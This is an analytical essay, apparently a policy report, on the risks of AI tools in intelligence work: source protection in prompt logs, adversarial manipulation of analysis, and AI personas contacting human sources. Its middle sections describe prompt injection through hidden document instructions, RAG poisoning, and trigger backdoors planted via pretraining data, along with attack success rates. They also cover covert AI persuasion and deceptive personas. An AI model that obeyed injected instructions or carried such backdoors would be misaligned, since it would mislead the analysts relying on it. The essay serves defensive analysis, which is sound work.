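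To keep combined passages from exposing a source, an agency could give each draft the strictest label of any passage used in it. This rule is simple, but most drafts would soon be too restricted to share. A more precise rule would block any description of a source that fits fewer than, say, 100 people. Someone would then have to know how many people fit each description, such as how many attended a particular meeting. The system would also have to track what earlier papers had revealed, because a reader could combine two harmless descriptions to identify the source. That record would be among the agency's most sensitive files.

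One way to limit what a model memorises is differential privacy, in which engineers add random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. Szep and colleagues found that it cut one measure of leakage from the discharge summaries by over 60 per cent but made training unstable. That reduction may be enough for a hospital, but an intelligence service seems to have little reason to accept the remaining risk for reports from human sources when it can leave them out of training altogether. It could still teach a model the house style using finished papers or invented examples.

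The hardest choice is how long to keep logs of analysts' prompts. Suppose 1,000 analysts each enter 40 prompts a day. An agency that deletes logs after 30 days holds about 1.2 million prompts, while one that keeps them for 30 months holds about 36 million. A thief who copies the second agency's log gets 30 times as many prompts, including questions about sources who have since moved into more sensitive jobs. Thirty months is a realistic period because a 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, requires civilian agencies to keep most security logs for that long, with the first 12 months readily accessible.

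Deleting logs can also make it harder to investigate spies and correct mistakes. Hanssen searched the FBI's case database for his own name and address to find out whether anyone suspected him. The searches left a record, but the FBI did not routinely review such records. If it had deleted them after a month, investigators could not have learned later what he had looked for. Similarly, if an agency discovers in June that a drafting tool has been dropping caveats since January, it needs the old prompts to identify which papers to correct. Ratcliffe's promise to correct course and Graves's plan to inspect AI systems both depend on logs that a source's case officer might prefer to destroy.

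An agency can ease the conflict by separating two kinds of record. It would keep a limited log for years, showing who used the tool, when, which documents the software retrieved and which model version answered. It would encrypt the full text of prompts and answers and divide the key between the security office and an independent auditor, so that neither could read the text alone. A hacker who copied the encrypted file would gain little. If the danger to a particular source grew, the agency could destroy the key to that source's material, but it could then no longer investigate that part of its past.

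The thin log would still need protection, because it would show which officers suddenly began opening files on the energy ministry. The people who hold the keys would also be targets. A service can avoid the problem for the few files that contain sources' real names by keeping those files out of AI systems entirely. This would be somewhat less convenient for case officers but wouldn't affect analysts, who were never allowed to open those files.

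## Can an adversary steer the analysis?

The energy ministry in the gas case may stage calls and documents to mislead foreign analysts. Ordinary office work involves much less deliberate deception. An insurer's AI tool will receive some fraudulent claims, but most claimants tell the truth and few know how the tool works.

If an intelligence service uses a commercial model, its adversary can often rent the same one, give it a forged document, read the summary and edit the forgery until the summary contains the sentence the adversary wants. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies persuaded German intelligence that the main attack would come near Calais, using false radio traffic, dummy equipment and German spies whom the British had caught and turned. However, they could not try out a false message on a German analyst first.

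American planning for generative AI began with accidental errors. The open-source intelligence strategy of March 2024 called for new tradecraft for the technology, and the passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024) named the risks as "inaccuracies and hallucinations". An adversary can also cause errors deliberately, in at least four ways.

| Route | What the adversary must control | What changes in the output | What the analyst sees |
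|---|---|---|---|
| False material online | Pages that a search will find on a subject few others cover | The model repeats a false claim | A fluent answer with a working reference |
| Poisoned training data | Text that a developer collects long before anyone uses the model | The model behaves differently when a certain trigger appears | Normal results in every test without the trigger |
| Prompt injection | One document that an AI agent will open | The agent follows an outsider's instruction, such as to ignore a file | An ordinary draft, unless she reads the logs |
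| Invented human reporting | A source, or someone who wants to become one | The model accurately summarises a lie | A detailed report that fits what she already knows |

### False material on the open web

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites with very few human readers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that AI systems were the intended audience. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots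 repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), soon found a much lower rate. In April 2025, the researchers entered 13 prompts into four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent linked to a Pravda site, but only four answers used such a link to support a false claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

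The researchers concluded that data voids explained the links to Pravda sites better than a successful campaign to "groom" the models. A data void is a subject on which reliable outlets have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. All 34 links came from narrow prompts, 14 from questions that NewsGuard had written and 20 from questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Prompts about broad claims that newspapers had already debunked produced none.

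The choice of prompts cannot explain the whole difference between 33 and 5 per cent. Ten of the academic study's 13 prompts were narrow, and the chatbots still rarely endorsed the claims. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, including some weaker ones, and used different counting rules. The academic study was also small, with 13 prompts on one day. A data void does not rule out manipulation, because an adversary can look for one and fill it.

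Several measurements from 2026 help narrow the range. By far the largest, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The British think tank Demos used claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation in its test, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

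| Test | Published | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | March 2025 | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | October 2025 | 416 answers, four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, in InternetUA | July 2026 | 3,000 answers, five models | About one in six supported the claim, and 52% rebutted it |
| NPR | August 2026 | 30 questions, six chatbots | About three-quarters debunked the claim |
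| GDI | October 2026 | 128 answers from each of two models | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 answers, five models | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The tests counted different things. NPR treated muddled answers as failures, while GDI's 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 per cent. That is about 34 per cent of all Mistral Large's answers on these subjects and 20 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, both well above the rates in the two academic studies.

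These results are fairly reassuring for the general public, since most people ask about events that many reporters have covered. Greene and Shapiro found even less propaganda in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine. But analysts often have to answer questions that reporters have not. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported that it had, but according to GDI it had not. Mistral's model answered the question eight times. Some answers reported no evidence for the claim, and others confirmed it. An analyst who asked once would not know which kind she had received, so asking several times is an easy precaution.

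Breaking news is also a data void for a few hours or days. In October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The language of a question also affects the answer. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders when researchers asked in Chinese instead of English, and the pattern held for other countries with little press freedom. Analysts who follow good practice and search in the local language may therefore get more of the government's version.

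Blocking known propaganda sites doesn't reliably keep their claims out of an AI's answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose search results included them fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before. With so few answers, the test could have missed a modest effect, but claims also spread to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda pages, and services are unlikely to block Wikipedia.

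A curated library like the one behind OSIRIS keeps out most of this material, but an adversary may need to get only a few texts into it. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five misleading texts for each target question to collections of millions, and the models they tested gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote those texts to match the questions, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But the energy ministry can easily get its own press releases and maintenance schedules into the library, because analysts want them there.

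### Poisoned training data

An adversary can also try to change the model itself by planting text that a developer will later collect for training. Researchers used to assume that this required control of a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

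The trigger worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. When the trigger was absent, the models wrote normally. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

An adversary trying to steer an assessment would want something subtler than gibberish, which any analyst would notice at once. A model might, for example, play down evidence about one minister. The study did not test whether subtler behaviour needs more documents, or whether a planted trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest model tested was also small compared with those agencies buy.

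Two studies from 2026 looked at whether planted behaviour survives later training, and their results point in opposite directions.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) first used simulations to test whether an outsider's text would reach the training data through public comments on web pages. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page that a planted comment gets through. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot for one person but manageable for a state with automated accounts.

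The planted text favoured one company over a rival. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the largest amount of planted text raised the preference for that company by 19 percentage points. Only 2.6 points of that increase remained after the model was given ordinary training as an assistant. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained AI agents to work on a computer and, by poisoning only their early training data, taught them to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived clean later training, and larger models were more vulnerable. The largest model, with four billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test tasks when the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in the victim's own files. With a rare trigger that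 the attacker had to place in a document, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

Hu and colleagues' main experiments used far more poisoned text than the earlier study's 250 documents. They planted 100 million tokens (word fragments), or 0.1 per cent of 100 billion, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000. But the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked at 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens.

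The two results may be compatible. A general preference for one company affects many ordinary conversations, so later training has many chances to correct it. But if a trigger never appears in later training, that training may leave the planted behaviour intact. If so, an adversary would find it hard to give a model a general pro-Russian slant, but easier to plant a reaction to a rare name that only a few specialists would type. Neither study used a model as large as those intelligence services rely on. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depends on both model size and training stage, which is a reason not to extrapolate either trend very far.

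This route is slow and uncertain. The adversary cannot choose which pages a developer collects, and cannot tell whether the attempt worked until the developer releases its next model. There seems to be no public case of a foreign service doing this to a model that an intelligence agency used.

Training a model further on an agency's own reports gives a patient adversary a more direct way to tamper with it. Souly and colleagues found that the number of doctored examples also mattered most at this stage, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A hostile service that controls a source can supply the text for some of the agency's reports, though a reports officer who rewords them would probably break a trigger that depended on exact phrasing. Keeping source reporting out of training prevents this attack and also protects the source's name.

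An adversary that builds the model does not need to poison it to steer the analysis. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so the analyst can at least see that something is missing.

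### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it analyzes as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the documents. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers containing instructions, hidden from human readers, that told AI reviewers to praise the work. A foreign ministry might use the same method to influence an AI's assessment of its documents.

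In the gas case, the ministry could add a line to a routine document telling any AI system that reads it to treat the maintenance schedule as out of date. An agent that followed this instruction would leave the schedule out of its draft. The analyst could question a false claim about the pipeline because it would appear in the draft, but an injected instruction can affect how the agent handles every other document without leaving a trace there.

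Most organisations can partly protect themselves by not opening files from strangers, but an intelligence service works hard to obtain an adversary's emails and files, and then wants software to read all of them. Isolating the network doesn't keep hostile documents out, because the service itself brings them in. Isolation does make it much harder for an AI agent to send secrets out, so the main remaining danger is a distorted analysis.

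An injection attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker can make more attempts. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a test that the security company Gray Swan ran with a collection of especially strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6 per cent of cases, and at least one of 100 in 63 per cent. Against Google's and OpenAI's leading models of that month, a single attempt succeeded about 12.5 per cent of the time. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed in 38 per cent of cases, and at least one of 100 in 99 per cent. The measured figures are lower, which suggests that the model resisted in some situations however often the attacker tried.

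*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that came closer to the analyst's problem. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user didn't reveal it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models released since then may resist better, but even a rate of 0.5 per cent would matter to an intelligence service whose agents read thousands of hostile documents a day, especially if the adversary had rehearsed on the same model.

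Reported success rates for defences also depend on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

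One defence is to separate planning from reading. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted documents but cannot use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden actions. The system completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks with a guarantee against certain attacks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

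That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of preventing a stolen file or an unauthorised message. But the guarantee covers only actions, and the second model still writes the summary. A hidden instruction could make it leave out a paragraph, giving the analyst a misleading draft without breaking the guarantee. A service could partly check for this by having a separate model summarise each document alone, so that an instruction in one file couldn't affect the summaries of the others, and then comparing those summaries with the agent's draft.

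### Sources who invent their reports with AI

The other three routes deceive a machine. A fabricator deceives the case officer, and the machine then passes on the lie.

Fabricating intelligence has always taken talent. In 1941 Juan Pujol, a Spaniard living in Lisbon, sold German intelligence his reports about Britain, a country he had never visited. He worked from a guidebook, maps and railway timetables. The Germans didn't notice his mistake when he wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. Pujol later worked for the British and invented a network of 27 informants for them.

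Mulligan expects AI to make fabrication by sources more common and harder to detect. A source could give a model his colleagues' names, the structure of his ministry, his past reports and what he knows of his case officer's personality and usual questions, then ask for plausible new reports. In a country with heavy surveillance, he would be unwise to do this on a commercial service, but he could run a model on his own computer. People who have never had access to secrets could invent a career that suggests they had. Forging photographs and documents used to require the help of an intelligence service, but now anyone can do it. Mulligan writes that sources "may already be using" AI in this way, but he gives no example.

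Services usually test a source by comparing what he said with what later happened. This works less well against a fabricator who uses a language model, because the model tends to produce what is likely. If governments do the expected thing 80 per cent of the time, a source who always reports the expected thing will be right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything. A service should give more weight to surprising, specific reports that turned out to be true. It can also ask the source about small matters that it already knows from another secret channel and that no model could guess, such as who missed last Tuesday's meeting.

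AI might also detect liars. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy by analysing faces, though only in a laboratory. Even if it were as accurate in the field, it would flag many honest people. Suppose a service has 1,000 sources, 20 of whom are fabricators. With a 2 per cent error rate, the system would flag about 20 fabricators and about 20 of the 980 honest sources. About half of the sources it flagged would be honest, and some of them might be the service's best.

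### Ten false calls for every real one

Software that catches 95 per cent of fakes would still let many through in Mulligan's example, in which an adversary generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one. Suppose there are 20 real calls and 200 fakes a day, and the software also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real calls. That leaves 19 real calls and ten fakes, so about a third of what the analysts hear is still invented. A second check that was equally accurate but used completely different evidence would leave about 18 real calls and, on average, half a fake. A second program that listened for the same flaws in the audio would remove few of the remaining ten fakes.

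Mulligan would use a human source as the second check. A source in the ministry might know that the minister was on a plane when he supposedly telephoned the pipeline company. Such a source would be very valuable for verifying a few important calls, but one person cannot verify 220 a day.

Faking calls at this rate would also be harder than generating the voices. The telephones at both ends have to be where their owners are, and the fake calls have to agree with one another and with later events. The ministry's own staff must not act on the fakes, so somebody has to keep a record of which calls are real, and a foreign service could try to steal that record. Mulligan's scenario assumes that listeners can't tell the fakes from real calls, but the audio may become convincing long before details such as the phones' locations and the calls' consistency with later events.

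### Comparing kinds of evidence

Supporters of AI can reply that an intelligence service is harder to deceive when it compares several kinds of collection, because the deceiver has to keep every account consistent. Software can check each new report against thousands of others without fatigue.

The reply is strongest where the evidence is expensive to fake. Suppose the ministry wants its neighbour to believe that it will cut gas supplies, though it does not intend to. With AI it can produce calls, emails, leaked minutes and online rumours for almost nothing. To make the compressor station look idle to a satellite, it may have to stop selling gas. An analyst should therefore give the satellite image more weight than another hundred emails, and more than she would have given it before AI made emails so cheap to forge. Mulligan's case for human sources also applies to any evidence that depends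 on physical events.

Comparing several channels does not help if one adversary controls them all. In 1944 the Germans compared their spies' reports with intercepted radio traffic and found that they agreed, because the Allies had written both. Software that counted agreement would have assigned higher confidence with each report. Software also needs to assess who could have produced each piece of evidence and what they would have had to give up to do so. A model can help list the possibilities, but there has been little public testing of whether it can detect deliberate deception by a foreign service. Comparing channels also requires software to search across compartments, which increases the risk to sources.

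Analysts can notice evidence that contradicts a source and still explain it away. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist. An American presidential commission reported in 2005 that satellite images had shown a wall across the path the vehicles would have used at one of the sites he described. Analysts noticed the wall but speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them, and they kept believing him. Software could find many more contradictions like this one, but it would not have prevented that explanation. Analysts can make a contradiction harder to explain away by writing down, before they look at the images, what they would have to see to stop believing the source.

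## Should AI communicate with human sources?

American intelligence relied on a source known as Curveball despite having almost no direct contact with him. German officers questioned him and passed on reports, and the one US official who met him before the Iraq War, a Defense Department doctor, came away with doubts. If an intelligence service let AI handle its contact with sources, its officers would similarly have little direct contact with the sources they were responsible for.

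An intelligence service can give AI a smaller or larger role in communicating with human sources. AI can advise a case officer before a meeting and leave her to decide what to say. It can draft messages that she edits and sends. It can make first contact with a stranger, writing under an invented identity, or persona. Or it can stay in contact with a recruited source, answering his questions and passing on instructions, perhaps for years. The biggest step is from drafting to first contact, because a foreign official can then receive a message that nobody in the service has read.

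Advice carries the least risk, since the officer can ignore it. Mulligan writes that an officer could already receive it during a meeting, through a hidden earpiece or glasses with a display, though she may miss a change in the source's face while she reads a prompt. Drafting messages is riskier. The energy ministry official in the gas case knows how his case officer writes, and if a tool suddenly smooths her messages, he may suspect that someone else has taken over her account. Fifty officers who use the same tool may also begin to sound alike.

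### A fictional recruitment by software

The most detailed public depiction of first contact by AI is the short story that a language model wrote for SCSP. In the story, set in 2028, a targeting system called MARA helps a case officer approach a foreign ministry researcher codenamed ALMOND.

| Stage | What the software does | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Scans public, commercial and secret data and flags ALMOND, citing anonymous posts about research ethics, travel and signs of frustration | Reviews the results |
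| Plan | Scores ALMOND's suitability, access and motivation, and proposes an approach | Authorises contact |
| First contact | Writes to ALMOND for a week as an anonymous member of a technical message board | Approves no individual messages, as far as the story shows |
| Handover | Supplies the whole conversation, with an analysis of ALMOND's mood | Takes over once ALMOND has offered a secure way to stay in touch |
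| Meeting | Helps to design a lecture and sends prompts to a device the officer wears | Meets ALMOND, posing as a corporate recruiter |
| Report | Drafts an account of the meeting and suggests a colleague of ALMOND's as another target | Corrects and approves the account, and allows research on the colleague but no contact |
| Alarm | Detects that ALMOND's device has connected to a network linked to cyber-espionage, and recommends a delay | Accepts the delay |
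| Evening review | Finds signs that a rival's AI may be manipulating ALMOND | Authorises disinformation to hide the operation |

The officer makes most of the decisions, but the software works alone for a week while ALMOND is deciding whether to trust a stranger. The signs of a hostile operation appear only after the officer has shown ALMOND her face. By then, ALMOND has behaved just like a dangle, a person whom a hostile service sends to pose as a willing source. The software's criteria fit an angry official who posts his doubts online, warms to a stranger within days and offers a secure channel, so a rival who can guess those criteria can fabricate such a person.

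Another problem in the search stage is that the people a system like MARA finds most easily may already be under suspicion. MARA attributes anonymous posts to a named researcher. If American software can do that, the researcher's own security service probably can too, since it also has his office computer and telephone records.

### What scale and distance would buy

The United States has had no embassy in Iran since 1979, so the CIA has to recruit Iranians abroad or online, as Schectman and Sharafedin (2022) explain in a Reuters investigation. Gholamreza Hosseini, an engineer they interviewed, says he offered the agency information about the Natanz nuclear site through its public website in 2007 and waited a month for a reply. Software could have answered him in Persian the same day and asked what he had access to.

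An AI system could also talk with many potential sources at once. SCSP points out that a language model can keep up small talk for months, recall every earlier exchange and never lose track of its cover story. Suppose one in 100 well-chosen officials would eventually agree to help. A case officer who can cultivate five officials at a time has about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of them would agree. A system holding 300 conversations would reach three such officials, on average.

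Distance also protects officers, who won't be expelled or arrested if a persona fails. But the official who answered it can still be arrested in his own country, even if he never agreed to spy. Schectman and Sharafedin interviewed a retired Iranian official who had gone to the US embassy in Abu Dhabi about a visa. He says a consular officer called Steve kept asking about Iran's aviation and defence industries, and that he broke off contact when he understood why. Iran arrested him in 2015 and sentenced him to ten years. Reuters could not independently confirm the meetings, but five former US officials described the same ploy.

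SCSP proposes that a person approve each target and each formal recruitment. Approval at recruitment would have come too late for this man, who was never recruited. An officer with 300 targets to approve may check each one only briefly. A service that loses nothing when an approach fails also has less reason to hold back, though the failure harms the official as much as before.

Rival intelligence services already use false personas. According to SCSP, the Israeli security service Shin Bet revealed in 2024 that Iranian operatives had posed online as Israelis, including job recruiters in Haifa and Jerusalem, to enlist Israeli civilians. Microsoft has reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used language models to help write deceptive messages. People ran these operations, and AI at most helped with drafting. SCSP's survey of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea includes no example of software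 that recruited and handled a source by itself.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Whether an AI could persuade someone to spy is a separate question from whether it should. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is persuasive. In four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the subjects, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI shifted people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters shifted it by about 8. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

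The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from the length and speed of its replies. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. An AI secretly posing as a person would need the same limits, and would lose the same advantage, because a nervous official who gets a 300-word answer in a second would know he is talking to software.

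In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. A case officer needs a source to stay willing for years, but the AI's effects faded within months. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the fundraisers' was detectable. The AI's effect on opinions had also shrunk, from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months.

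Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling when their partner had made things up. So an intelligence service that trained a model only to persuade would not necessarily train it to tell the truth.

Slow, covert persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion in one experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study that recruited 3,160 American voters to use a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds. The researchers treated one survey answer as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted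 that vote by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A persona that waits months for an official to mention his minister would have the same difficulty, and an official who notices a strange interest in his work may stop replying or even report it.

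Neither experiment tested recruitment. The participants were paid volunteers who risked losing at most a pound. Nobody asked them to betray an employer, hide it from their families and risk prison. Both studies also measured averages across ordinary people, while an intelligence service looks for the few who already have a motive. An AI could have no average effect on 1,000 officials and still find the one who was already willing to spy, or it could move opinions by 20 points without producing a single source. Success in espionage also requires that the source survive and tell the truth, which a survey at the end of a chat cannot measure.

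### How one website exposed hundreds

More conversations also give a hostile service more chances to detect one. Suppose 2 per cent of the officials whom a service approaches report the approach or are dangles (bait planted by the hostile service). A case officer with five contacts has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. An AI system with 300 contacts would have six on average. The damage then depends on whether the hostile service can use those six conversations to uncover the other 294.

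The CIA has lost a network in this way without any AI. From about 2009 to 2013, its internet-based system for messaging sources failed, first in Iran and then elsewhere. According to *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran* (Dorfman and McLaughlin, 2018), the agency was warned about the system but did not repair it until more than two dozen sources had died in China. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that John Reidy, a contractor, had recognised the weakness years before and lost his job in 2011.

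Hosseini says that in 2008 he received access to one part of this system, a Persian football news site called Iraniangoals.com. Typing a password into its search bar opened a hidden message window. Iranian officers arrested him at Tehran airport in late 2010 while he was on his way to meet the CIA in Bangkok. His interrogators seemed to know everything already, and he spent nearly ten years in prison.

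Reuters found the site in an internet archive and asked two specialists to examine it. Anyone who opened the page's code could see the labels "message", "compose" and, for the search bar, "password". The CIA had given each site to only one source so that one arrest would not expose the rest. But it had bought hosting in bulk, and many sites had consecutive internet addresses, so finding one could lead to others. Some also had similar names, such as Iraniangoalkicks.com. Once Iran had found a few sites, it only had to watch who visited them.

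One of the specialists, Bill Marczak of the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, had located more than 350 sites by the time Reuters published. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) reports a network of 885 sites in at least 29 languages, all found by starting from a single site. It concludes that a "motivated amateur sleuth" could probably have mapped the network while the sites were online.

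The shared design may not explain every loss. Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018) reports that Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer, may have contributed to China's discovery of a similar system. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to spy for China. Reuters says only that the website "likely led" to Hosseini's capture.

The CIA nominally kept its sources separate from one another, but a common template linked them. Mass-producing AI personas could create similar links. The personas would need accounts, addresses and software, which a service in a hurry might buy in bulk. Many personas running on one model could also share habits of writing and timing, such as taking a similar time to reply or turning to the target's grievances after about the same number of friendly messages. A hostile service that collected a few samples from dangles could search its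 officials' correspondence for the same habits.

The comparison can't show how strong those habits would be, because no AI wrote the CIA's messages and the weakness was in the code and hosting. A model can give each persona its own spelling, interests and working hours, which is more variety than the football sites had. A service could also have a second model look for links between its personas before using any of them. There seems to be no public test of whether these measures work against an opponent with a state's access to telephone and internet records.

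The agency's choice of who received the websites may be a better guide to the future than the way the websites failed. Former officers told Reuters that the best sources got custom-made tools, while the mass-produced sites went to sources who had not been fully vetted or had limited access. One officer described them as "not worth the investment of advanced tradecraft." An AI handler would be cheap, so services will be tempted to assign it to the same kinds of sources. It might give them more attention than they get now, but a breach would expose them together.

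### Wrong advice, false promises and stolen identities

SCSP suggests that software could draw on tradecraft manuals to give a recruited source immediate security advice. Suppose the energy ministry official writes that a stranger has been standing outside his flat, and asks what to do before tomorrow's meeting. The software retrieves an older manual that recommends leaving his telephone switched off, and passes this on in reassuring language. The advice was once correct, but SCSP warns in the same document that a telephone that suddenly falls silent now attracts attention. The official has no colleague to ask. A case officer could make the same mistake with one source, but an outdated page in a shared library could affect every source the software advises.

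An AI that communicates with sources may make promises that are hard to take back. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. A CIA source has no such remedy, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) that people who say they spied for the agency cannot sue it to enforce the promises it made them. The agency can make few large promises because it gets only about 100 visas a year for sources worldwide, according to former officers who spoke to Reuters. All six Iranians whom Schectman and Sharafedin interviewed said nobody had firmly promised to help them if they were caught, but all had believed that help would come.

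People may hear a promise even when an officer has avoided making one, and a model used to keep a frightened source talking could easily make one outright, such as "We will look after your family." A supervisor reviewing the log might not see the promise until after the source had acted on it. A filter could hold messages that mention money, visas or rescue until an officer approves them, but those messages are often urgent.

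An agency may also be unable to tell who is writing a source's messages. In 1942 German counterintelligence captured a Dutch radio operator working for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) and made him keep transmitting. He left out his agreed security check to warn SOE. SOE overlooked the omission and kept parachuting agents into the Netherlands, where the Germans caught about fifty of them. Software is better suited to this part of the job than tired officers, because it can reject every message that lacks the check.

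A correct answer to a security check proves only that the writer knows the secret, which a captured source may have given up. Officers have also relied on knowing a source's voice, his jokes and the way he complains, but a model that has read his old messages can imitate those. The source has even less evidence of who is writing to him, and his own security service can run a persona that claims to be the CIA to see whether he answers. If he later learns that the understanding friend who persuaded him to risk his life was a program, SCSP expects him to feel betrayed and probably stop cooperating.

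### Screening people who walk in

Mulligan's proposal is narrower because it concerns walk-ins, who approach the service themselves. An "AI officer" would meet them first. Some of the best sources in history were walk-ins, so a service cannot refuse to see them, but each meeting shows a stranger an intelligence officer's face. Mulligan thinks current technology can help identify the problematic ones, whom other embassy staff can then "safely" turn away.

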